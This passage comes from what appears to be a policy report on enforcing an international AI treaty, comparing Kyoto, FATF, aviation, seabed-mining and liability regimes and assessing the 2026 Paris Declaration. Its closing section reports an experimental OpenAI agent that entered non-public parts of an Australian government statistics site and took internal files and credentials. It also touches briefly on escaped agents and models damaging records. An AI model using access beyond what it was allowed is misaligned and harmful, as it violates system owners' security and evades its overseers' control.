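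A caution is a formal warning to the state. It may embarrass a government that cares about its standing, but an administration that rejects "global governance" of AI might present it at home as proof of independence. A caution affects a company directly only if someone outside the government acts on it, such as an insurer that raises the company's premium. Suspending a state's treaty rights can cost its companies money whether or not outsiders react.

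### Bulgaria's seven months outside the carbon market

The Kyoto Protocol let states with emissions targets trade emission credits only if they had a reliable national system for estimating their emissions. In autumn 2009 international experts visited Bulgaria and found that its figures were not complete, consistent or accurate enough. They finished their report on 9 March 2010, and the Protocol's enforcement branch confirmed a finding of non-compliance on 28 June.

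Bulgaria told the branch that it lacked money and staff, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2010). EurActiv's *Bulgaria Suspended from CO2 Emissions Trading* (2010) reports that a single employee handled the country's yearly reports, and that the environment ministry had to call her in from maternity leave when the experts came. But the government expected €250 million from carbon sales that year. Ten more officials at €20,000 each would have cost €200,000, less than a thousandth of that. The shortage seems to have been mostly a matter of priorities, and a committee should check whether a state could fund the work itself before recommending aid.

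The branch declared Bulgaria non-compliant, required a plan within three months and suspended the country from the Protocol's carbon markets. It found the first plan inadequate, partly for failing to analyse the causes of the problem. Bulgaria then submitted a new plan, and experts visited again. The branch restored the country's trading rights on 4 February 2011, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's note *The compliance procedure with respect to Bulgaria* (2011).

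The suspension appears to have worked after advice had failed. Earlier expert reviews had consistently called for substantial improvements, but many of their recommendations went unheeded. Bulgaria satisfied the branch within 221 days of the suspension, although the experts had not expected significant improvement to show until the review of its 2011 figures. The suspension was probably not the only cause, since Bulgaria already had a work plan when it took effect, and a new environment minister was eager to blame the previous government.

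Bulgaria's suspension from Kyoto emissions trading also restricted companies. Novinite's *Bulgaria Back in Emissions Trade Game as It Regains Kyoto Accreditation* (2011) reports that 132 industrial plants had been about to sell their quotas under the European Union's trading scheme. A European Commission spokeswoman quoted by EurActiv said they could still trade EU allowances but could not deliver them until the suspension ended. At the May 2010 price of €15.50 a tonne, a plant with 100,000 spare allowances would have had about €1.55 million tied up.

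These plants had not caused the shortfall and could not fix it. The suspension gave them reason to complain to the ministry but not to emit less, and the finding did not concern whether Bulgaria was meeting its emissions target. An AI treaty that suspended a state's right to buy advanced chips would have a similar effect. It would hurt every developer in the country, including the careful ones, and would change the behaviour of the company at fault only if the government then put pressure on that company.

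The enforcement branch also suspended three other countries in the region, as Mondaq's *Three Central and Eastern European Countries Suspended from Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* describes. All wanted access to the market. The Protocol was less effective against a state willing to leave. A party that missed its emissions target had to make up the difference plus 30% in the next period, so a party that exceeded its target by 10 million tonnes would have had to make up 13 million. Canada was far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw.

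### Money-laundering lists and aviation ratings

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. Countries on the grey list are working with the FATF to correct their deficiencies. For countries on the black list, the FATF asks other states to take extra precautions or countermeasures. At the end of October 2026, the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and Bulgaria had just come off the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

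Grey-listing is essentially a caution and does not formally restrict transactions, but banks read the lists. American regulators tell their banks to take them into account, and HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) covers extra checks on customers established in high-risk countries. A company may therefore have to answer more questions because of where it is established, whatever its own record.

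*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, describes how blacklisting a country puts pressure on its government. Banks and investors treat a listing as information about risk and may restrict the country's access to capital. Banks inside the country then lobby for new laws so that they can do business abroad again, according to UCLA's summary of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Those laws bind the banks, so a measure against a state can change the conduct of its companies, though slowly.

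Researchers disagree about how strong the market pressure is. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reports a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows after grey-listing. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2021) reports results that cast doubt on whether markets explain the FATF's influence.

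Some of the disagreement may come from poor data. Banks can adjust while the FATF is still evaluating a country, so comparing the years before and after a listing may miss part of the effect. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used more frequent data and looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decisions. They estimate that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that a country recovers only 40% to 70% of the loss after it leaves the list. At the higher estimate, a country with a quarterly GDP of $50 billion would lose $1.3 billion in inflows, and $390 million to $780 million of that would still be missing after delisting.

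Lagarda and Verastegui measured money flows, and they caution that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. They also cite other researchers who argue that listed developing countries can get stuck in cycles of superficial compliance. Their most important finding for AI may be that the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Investors who avoid a small listed country have plenty of alternatives, but they would have far fewer if a committee listed the United States.

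Aviation ratings affect companies more directly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses states' oversight against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that oversight falls short. From May 2021 to September 2023, it gave Mexico the lower of its two ratings, which meant Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones. The rating concerned Mexico's regulator, so the restriction applied to every Mexican airline regardless of its own safety record.

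When the European Union bans all the airlines of a badly supervised country, it can reduce that unfairness by exempting individual carriers. In 2009 it let Garuda and three other Indonesian airlines return while the rest stayed banned. An AI treaty could similarly exempt a developer that opened its laboratories to outside inspectors. Companies would then have a reason to cooperate even if their government did not.

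### Certifying countries to trade in AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies the aviation and money-laundering models to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. Its assessors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could reliably enforce them. The domestic regulator would then deal with the developers.

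The rules might require national licences for large models (for example, those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

International sanctions often fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues would therefore make imposing trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate, so avoiding enforcement would take political effort. They acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and that the departure of a few large markets could weaken the arrangement.

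One advantage of certifying jurisdictions is that foreign inspectors need not handle a developer's secrets. Governments have reason to worry about such access, because some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. Countries with few experts could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on direct access to uncertified models would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with their help.

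The harm to compliant companies could also be greater than in banking. Suppose a country has four developers, each selling $20 billion a year to certified countries, and the country loses its certificate after failing to supervise one of them. The companies stand to lose $80 billion a year in sales, three quarters of it from the three that followed the rules. Those three would have a strong reason to report a rival early and to lobby for a better regulator, but they might also lobby the regulator to hide the problem.

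Two features of the proposal limit this danger. Certification depends on the quality of supervision, so a careful government should not lose its certificate because one company deceived it. The regulator could also lose the certificate by hiding a problem. It is less clear whether other countries would ever decertify the United States or China. Doing so would cut them off from many of the best models, and the United States could retaliate by withholding chips. Certification therefore seems much better suited to preventing a small country from becoming a haven for badly supervised laboratories than to disciplining the current home states.

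### Contracts and liability that bind the company

The law of the sea comes close to giving an international body direct authority over a company. The International Seabed Authority grants contracts to seabed miners, and it can inspect their equipment and fine them in proportion to the violation. If a miner ignores warnings and commits serious, persistent and wilful violations, the Authority can suspend or end the contract. The miner can challenge these penalties before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and except in an emergency, the Authority must give it a reasonable chance to do so before enforcing them.

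A contract like this lets the Authority change the company's incentives without waiting for its government to act. The sponsoring state must still supervise the miner alongside the Authority. However, the arrangement works only if the Authority controls something the company wants. Even then, a company can bypass the Authority, as The Metals Company did when it applied for an American permit instead.

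No international body controls access to the computing power that AI developers need. The parties to an AI treaty could control access by forbidding chip suppliers and cloud providers under their jurisdiction to serve any large developer that had not signed a contract with the treaty body. The threat of losing access would work well if the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment took part, but poorly otherwise. The ban would also take effect slowly against a company that already owned its data centres.

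Civil-liability treaties make companies pay for damage through national courts. Under the conventions on oil spills, a tanker's owner is liable for pollution damage without proof of fault, with a few exceptions such as war. The owner must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The conventions cap the owner's liability at about 90 million special drawing rights (SDR) for the largest tankers. An SDR is an international unit worth slightly more than a dollar. A fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea raises the total available to 203 million SDR, and some countries belong to a further fund that raises it to 750 million. The nuclear liability conventions similarly make a plant's operator liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.

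This approach would solve a problem left by the 2011 seabed opinion, under which the victims of a bankrupt miner get nothing from a state that supervised it diligently. Suppose an AI treaty required each large developer to carry $1 billion of insurance and all large developers to jointly finance a $4 billion fund. If an escaped agent did $3 billion of damage, the developer's insurer would pay the first $1 billion and the fund would pay the other $2 billion, whether or not the government had been diligent. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect a developer's containment before selling it a policy.

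The treaty would have to define who the operator is. During training and internal use, it is clearly the developer. Once a customer runs the model, it could be the customer. But a small customer could not pay for a large accident, so the developer might have to remain liable for dangerous capabilities it failed to disclose. If anyone can download the weights, the original developer may be the only party victims can find.

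Liability has little effect on a violation that harms nobody, such as a forbidden training run whose model never leaves the company. A cap on liability also means the company stops paying for additional damage just when an accident becomes very serious. Money cannot remedy the catastrophes that most worry supporters of an AI treaty, because afterwards there may be no functioning court or nobody left to sue.

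### What the Paris Declaration promises

Companies can also make commitments alongside governments without a contract or a treaty. On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, lists nine heads of state or government, from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

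The wording varies a good deal from clause to clause.

| Subject | Who makes the promise | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Governments, researchers and developers | "committed to establishing" | A deadline and limits on risk |
| Publication of non-sensitive evaluation results | All signatories | "agree to publish" | A rule on who decides what is sensitive |
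| Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | "commit to ensure" | A standard to apply where no authority has set one |
| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | "recognize the need" | A promise to pass a law |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | To whom, and when |
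| Support for independent evaluation | Developers | Commit to it "where appropriate" | A right for evaluators to insist |
| Mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Developers | "commit to implement" | A duty to use them |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Any specific action |
| Internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | "committed to working on" it | A date for finishing |
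| Sharing information about serious incidents | Governments, researchers and developers | "committed to" sharing, but only "recognize the value" of better arrangements | A definition of an incident and a time limit |
| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | A body to check that they work |

The promise about shutdown mechanisms is probably the most useful, because an inspector could test it. It covers training and internal use, which several existing laws largely omit. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, so it does not cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A company could also keep the promise by installing a shutdown mechanism that it never uses.

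The clause on "strict compliance" refers to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little where those standards are voluntary or do not exist. The promise to support independent evaluation is limited to support "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so it is hard to use against a company that already gives evaluators very little access.

The developers promise more on their own than the governments do. The governments' only firm separate commitment is to offer channels for whistleblowers. They recognise a need for clear liability laws but do not commit to passing them, although they, unlike the companies, could do so.

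The declaration has no enforcement mechanism. It creates no body to receive reports, sets no schedule for them and attaches no consequence to a broken promise. It omits even the mildest step in the Montreal procedure, a request for an explanation within three months. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the complaint of the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks enforcement power. A consumer-protection agency might treat a company's broken public promise as deception, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done with privacy policies, but the agency would have to be willing to act.

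Another problem is that six of the nine companies that signed are based in countries whose leaders did not, so the governments with the most power to hold them to their promises have made none themselves. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. Only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia are based in countries whose leaders signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

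Even the text and the list of signatories were unsettled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six leaders and ten companies and is open to new endorsements. The tenth company is Tokyo-based Sakana AI. The Dutch list includes Japan but not Sakana. Canada's version also omits "verification" from a list of urgent goals, whereas the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it. A treaty avoids such confusion by naming an official who keeps the authentic text and records who has joined, and a joint commitment could easily do the same.

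### Duties for the state and the company together

The case for placing duties directly on the developer is that it controls the model. It can change a training run in an hour, while a finding against its government may take a year to produce a new regulation. A direct duty also puts the blame on the developer when it has deceived a competent government.

Critics worry about companies signing international texts alongside presidents. The Paris text lists "a State, a company or an international organization" together as actors that cannot manage the risks alone, and a developer that signs such a text may expect to help write the next one. Developers answer mainly to investors, while democratic governments answer to their citizens, and a developer that helps write the rules can make them expensive for its rivals.

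Duties do not by themselves make a company the equal of a state. International criminal law has imposed duties on individuals since the Nuremberg trials without making them sovereign. Seabed miners have duties to the International Seabed Authority and can take it to court, but they have no vote in it. Letting developers help make the rules would raise their status much more than requiring them to follow the rules. An AI treaty can let developers advise on technical standards and defend themselves before the committee while reserving every vote for the parties.

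The more serious danger is that governments will escape responsibility. A minister questioned about an accident could point out that the developer had promised to prevent it. The Paris Declaration makes that easier because it requires so little of governments. Voluntary duties are also weak because a company can decline them, as Google and Meta did, or abandon them when a competitor gets ahead.

Parallel duties can answer much of this objection. The treaty would require each party to ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction conducts an unapproved training run, and would separately prohibit developers from conducting one. A third clause would bar either from using the other's failure as a defence. National law would have to make the developer's duty compulsory and enforceable in the courts, so that the developer could not withdraw from it.

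If a developer hides a forbidden run from a careful government, only the developer is in breach. Under an ordinary "duty to ensure", nobody would be in breach of the treaty. If the government was careless, both are in breach, each for its own conduct. The developer might lose its licence or its access to chips, while the government has to submit a plan and risks losing treaty rights. The Seabed Disputes Chamber took a similar view of mining in 2011, when it described the liabilities of the contractor and the sponsoring state as existing in parallel.

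Drafters would still have to prevent double punishment for the same act. If the home state has already fined the developer $500 million and the treaty body would have imposed $800 million, the developer should owe the remaining $300 million. Without such a rule, a government might protect its company by refusing to fine it. But a simple deduction might lead a government to impose a token fine, keep that money at home, and leave the rest to the treaty body. The committee should therefore also review whether national penalties are adequate.

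Parallel duties work only if the home state joins. A developer in a country that stays out could still sign a contract with the treaty body to keep its access to foreign customers and data centres. But its government could forbid it to hand over records or admit inspectors, and the developer would then have to break either the contract or domestic law.

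## Deciding which state answers for a multinational developer

A company can be incorporated in one country, run from a second and train its models in a third. If something goes wrong, each government can say another is responsible, so an AI agreement has to specify which one the committee will question. At least six links between a company and a state could matter to that choice.

| Link | What it lets the state do | How easily the developer can move it |
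|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Impose duties on directors, demand company records | A new subsidiary takes a few weeks |
| Headquarters | Question managers, search offices | Months, and some managers will refuse to go |
| People who direct the training | Interview and penalise them, protect those who report problems | Slowly, although they can work on a data centre anywhere |
| Data centre | Inspect the building, cut the power | Years to build a new one, days to rent one |
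| Stored model | Seize or delete that copy | In under an hour |
| Market served | Set conditions for sale, block the service | The customers stay where they are |

The place where a model is stored is the weakest basis for assigning responsibility to a state. A model with two trillion parameters at one byte each takes up two terabytes, which can be copied abroad in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A rule based on where the developer is incorporated is not much stronger. A rule based on where the developer sells its products is the hardest to escape, but it gives a state little influence over a model that the developer uses only internally.

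### One training run, four states

Suppose a treaty between states A, B, C and D forbids unapproved training runs. A company incorporated and managed in state A trains a model for 90 days, without approval, in a data centre in state B. The chips belong to a cloud provider in state C, which can switch them off remotely. The company then sells the model in state D, where the model corrupts a hospital group's records.

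State A could have required its companies to get a licence before training models anywhere in the world, but it can't send inspectors into State B without B's consent. The committee should therefore ask A about its licensing law and what its officials asked the managers, but not why nobody inspected the building in B.

State B could have stopped the run on any of the 90 days. The company's foreign nationality does not excuse B, because the duty in *Corfu Channel* depends on where the activity takes place. B might reasonably say that it saw only that the chips were in use, and that everyone who knew their purpose was in A. The committee would then ask whether B required data centres to report what large customers were doing.

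State C could have required the provider to check for a training licence before switching on the chips. If it had no such rule, it answers for that omission. State D could not have prevented the training run, but it could have kept the model off its market until the company showed proof of approval. D is also the injured state, and under Article 39 of the Articles on State Responsibility its own negligence can reduce the reparation it receives.

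Each state thus answers for what it could have prevented. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Bosnian Genocide*, where the extent of a state's duty to prevent genocide depended on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it.

### One home state, divided duties or joint responsibility

#### One designated home state

The simplest rule makes one state answer for everything the company does. The committee then knows which state to contact, and that state knows that no other state will do the work. But if that state is A, the states that can inspect the building and switch off the chips have no duty to do so, and if A is not a party, no state answers for the company.

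A single-state rule can also produce two findings if it defines "home state" loosely. If the term means the place of incorporation or of management, a company incorporated in one state and run from another has two home states. Tax treaties have long dealt with companies that two countries claim as residents, either by choosing the place of effective management or by having the two tax authorities agree on one country. An AI treaty could use the same methods, with a deadline after which the committee chooses the state.

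#### Duties divided by function

Under the second rule, A supervises the managers, B the data centre, C the chips and D the sale. This makes each state responsible for what it can control and gives several governments a chance to notice a secret run. If three states each have a 20% chance of missing it, and their checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same forged logs, that chance rises to nearly 20%.

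Dividing functions between states leaves gaps. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a company splits a run equally between data centres in two countries, with 6×10²⁵ in each. The total of 1.2×10²⁶ is over the limit, but each host state sees only the half on its territory, which is under it. One state, probably state A, must therefore be responsible for adding up the figures.

The same run can also lead to findings against states A, B and C. That is fair if each neglected a different task, but the committee should record one unapproved run and three failures of supervision so that its statistics don't count the run three times.

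#### Joint responsibility

Under the third rule, the states share responsibility. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest guide. It covers cases where several states or international organisations contribute to an injury that cannot be divided between them. The Principles are an interpretation by scholars, not a treaty. They raise the possibility of joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible states.

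Suppose the damage in D is $900 million, and A and B were both careless. Under joint and several liability, D could collect the full amount from A, and A would have to recover B's share from B. D would have to show that each state's carelessness contributed to the harm, but not how much. Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility bars D from recovering more than it lost.

Space law can already make more than one state answer for the same launch. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the states that take part are jointly and severally liable for damage, and a state whose territory is used counts as a participant. If one of Swarm's unlicensed satellites had hit another country's spacecraft, India could have faced a claim because the rocket took off there, even though an American agency had refused permission.

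Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered Nauru while companies stripped much of the island for phosphate. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia alone at the ICJ, and Australia objected that the case could not go ahead without the other two states. The ICJ rejected the objection in 1992 but left open whether Australia would owe all of the reparation or only part. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand contributed A$12 million each.

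The Guiding Principles would help less with a forbidden run that harmed nobody, because their 2019 text defines injury as material or non-material damage and excludes "legal injury", the mere violation of another state's rights. It also confines shared responsibility to states and international organisations, so other rules govern the developer's own share. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) criticises the Principles' treatment of a single wrongful act by several states and argues that they make things more complex than they already are. This criticism matters less here, because A and B would each have committed a separate wrong by failing to supervise.

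Joint responsibility can also weaken the incentive to act, since each government may expect another to do the inspecting. If a committee issues one joint finding, the governments may argue over who has to fix the problem.

For prevention, dividing duties by function seems best, with one lead state to add up the computing totals and be the first to reply to the committee. The treaty could name as lead the state where the developer is managed, or the state that hosts the data centre if the state of management is not a party. It could reserve joint and several liability for compensation, where victims would otherwise have to sort out the developer's corporate structure.

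### Flags and sponsors of convenience

If a company can choose its home state, it has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Shipowners have done this for about a century. A ship must fly the flag of the state that registers it, and that state is mainly responsible for its safety. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which accept foreign-owned ships, register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage.

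When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, it was flying a Liberian flag and carrying oil for BP with an Italian crew. Its owner was controlled by an American oil company. The oil polluted British beaches, but Britain had no say in how Liberia supervised the ship.

The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. But in the 1999 *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this requirement is meant to make flag states perform their duties, not to let other states challenge a ship's registration. An AI treaty that required a "genuine link" between a developer and its home state without defining the term might likewise give other states no way to challenge that link.

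Port states found a better remedy in coordinated inspections. Since 1982, a group of mostly European maritime authorities has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its ports. It publishes lists of flags with good and bad records, inspects ships from the worst flags more often, and can ban those ships after repeated detentions. The states where AI developers sell their models could do the same. They would need to prove only that a developer's safety records were inadequate, not that its registration was a sham.

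In its 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber warned of the same danger in mining. It said that companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in developing countries hoping for lighter regulation, and that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger uniform environmental standards.

The label can be unfair. The law of the sea reserves some seabed areas for developing countries so that they can benefit from mining, and a small state may need a foreign company's money and ships to do so. A sponsoring state should be judged on whether it can and does supervise the company.

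### The Metals Company

The Metals Company, which is registered in Canada, wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. It has never needed Canada's sponsorship. Nauru sponsors its subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which has held an exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority since July 2011. Tonga sponsors another subsidiary, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which also holds an exploration contract. These contracts do not permit commercial mining, and the Authority still has not finished the rules for that, although Nauru triggered a two-year deadline in 2021.

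#### The application to the United States

In March 2025 the group's American subsidiary, TMC USA, announced that it would ask the United States for permission instead. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and licenses seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 law. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate such mining, and on 29 April TMC USA applied for many of the areas that its sister companies held under contracts with the Authority.

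In January 2026 the US merged its two permit reviews into one, as S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) reports. TMC USA then filed a consolidated application that enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

The company told investors that the American route did not cancel its contracts with the Authority, but that the company might "pivot fully" to the US system if the Authority's mining rules stalled or proved unworkable. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, said the Authority had no exclusive mandate over seabed mining. Greenpeace International's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026), a campaign group's brief based largely on company documents, notes that Barron was also a director of both NORI and TOML. It reports that the subsidiaries had agreed to share data with TMC USA and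 had renegotiated their sponsorship terms so that Nauru and Tonga would receive extra payments if the United States authorised the group to mine.

If that is right, both sponsors stand to gain from mining outside the system they are supposed to help enforce. The payments give a committee good reason to check a sponsor's statements about its contractor against other evidence, though they do not prove that either state has neglected its duties.

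#### The inquiry

In July 2025 the Council of the International Seabed Authority ordered an inquiry into contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. All 21 contractors replied that they were not at risk. One of them, NORI, added that the inquiry was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors, according to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

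In March 2026 the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, selected two contractors for further questions. It asked NORI whether it had contributed to any appropriation of seabed resources outside the Convention, acted inconsistently with its contract, or shared exploration data with outsiders. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session. On 5 June NORI and TOML filed cases against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first contentious cases the Chamber had received.

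NORI wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the Chamber declined, but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedure and questions so that NORI could answer within a reasonable time (ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026)). The Chamber has not yet decided whether the Authority treated NORI unfairly, and nobody has ruled on whether NORI broke its contract.

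The Metals Company welcomed the orders as protection for its subsidiaries, while the Authority stressed that they did not prejudge the merits. Nauru, the sponsoring state, renamed Naoero in 2026, had supported NORI and sent its vice-president to the hearing. The Authority had tried to exclude Nauru from that stage of the case, but the Chamber held that Nauru had a right to take part. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the government wants to protect its role as a sponsoring state and has called for fair and transparent rules.

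On 20 July, two days before NORI's contract was due to expire, the Council extended it for five years. Many members said that the inquiry was a separate matter. Greenpeace International (2026) complained that the Council had "rewarded" the company. Treating the two separately is defensible, because a state or contractor under investigation has not been found guilty, but the extension removed the Authority's most obvious source of pressure while the inquiry continues.

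In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has certified the exploration application. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

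#### Does Canada have to act?

Nauru and Tonga are responsible for supervising their contractors, but TMC USA is not one of them. The United States would license the mining, but it told the Convention's parties in June 2025 that the seabed regime does not bind it. The remaining candidate is Canada, which is a party to the Convention and home to the parent company.

Article 139 of the Convention requires parties to ensure that companies with their nationality, or that they or their nationals "effectively control", follow the seabed rules. On a literal reading, Canada must try to stop a Canadian company's American subsidiary from mining outside the system. Antsygina, in *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*, doubts that the drafters intended this. Canada lacks the contract and defined procedure that a sponsoring state uses to supervise a miner. Company law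 also treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent, and the parent's home state generally has no authority over what a foreign subsidiary does abroad.

Antsygina adds that even on the broad reading Canada would owe only due diligence. This considerably weakens the objection from company law, because Canada could regulate the parent's own decisions, such as financing the subsidiary, without treating the two companies as one. In July 2026 the Authority's members were still discussing what "effective control" means, and in March they had failed to agree on statements of liability from parent companies.

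### When the leading home states stay out

If the United States and China did not join, the committee would have no authority over them, and developers from other countries could take advantage of that. The Metals Company kept its rights inside one system while it looked for better terms outside. A developer could likewise keep a careful subsidiary in a party state and send its research to a sister company in a non-party state.

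Drafters should therefore make licence conditions cover the whole corporate group. A developer seeking a training licence in a party state would have to show that no affiliate anywhere conducts unapproved training runs, and report any transfer of model weights or training methods to an affiliate outside the treaty. The Seabed Authority asked NORI about data sharing more than ten months after TMC USA applied for its American permit. The Authority would have been in a stronger position if NORI's contract had required the company to report such sharing as it happened.

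The parties can also impose duties on themselves. The Secretary-General of the Seabed Authority has proposed asking the Chamber what member states must do under the Convention's duty not to recognise mining outside the system. Antsygina points out that a broad answer could oblige them to regulate the insurers, ports, refiners and commodity traders that such mining depends on, without the Chamber ruling on American law. An AI treaty could require from the start that no party let its market, chip industry or cloud providers support unapproved training, whoever does it.

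#### Market access

Suppose a developer outside the treaty sells $15 billion a year in party states, at a profit margin of 40%. If those states excluded it, it would lose $6 billion a year in profit. If compliance costs $2 billion a year, including the cost of delayed releases, it should comply. But if it sold only $4 billion a year in party states, it would lose $1.6 billion in profit by leaving, which is less than the cost of complying, so it would do better to leave. At this profit margin and compliance cost, the treaty needs members that together buy at least $5 billion of the developer's products a year.

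The condition should cover all the developer's large training runs, including those for internal models. Trade law probably allows this. In the *Shrimp–Turtle* dispute, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles adequately, once the United States applied it flexibly and had made serious efforts to negotiate. Parties would have to hold their own developers to the same standard.

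The greater obstacle, as with withdrawing a country's certificate, is that the parties would lose good models that their competitors abroad could still use.

#### Chips and cloud services

Some countries besides the United States and China have considerable power over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all took part, they could refuse to supply developers that train without approval.

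That would be hard to arrange. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would need a special form of membership in the treaty, like the one it holds as a "fishing entity" on a Pacific fisheries commission. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML and TSMC depend on American parts and software.

Cloud controls would be quicker but narrower. Parties can forbid data centres on their territory from training an outsider's unapproved models or running them for customers. A developer with its own data centres in Texas would lose little training capacity, but one expanding abroad to find electricity might lose a lot.

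#### A way to qualify without joining

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties, but Article 4 lets the parties exempt a non-party if they determine that it fully complies with the control measures and has submitted data to prove it. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would suit a government that rejects international supervision but is willing to regulate its own companies strictly. The United States could keep its own licensing authority, publish the results and ask the parties to accept its system as equivalent. The parties would still need enough evidence to judge that system, and the United States would have to decide whether to provide it in exchange for access to their markets.

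## A worked case of an OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training gained unauthorised access to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, and it told the agency on 10 September. The direct damage was small, but the incident raises most of the questions that a committee for an AI agreement would face, because a company under one government's jurisdiction lost control of a model that then entered another government's system.

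### The record from June to December

OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to rely on published figures, but when it had trouble finding them, it entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

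There it retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information.

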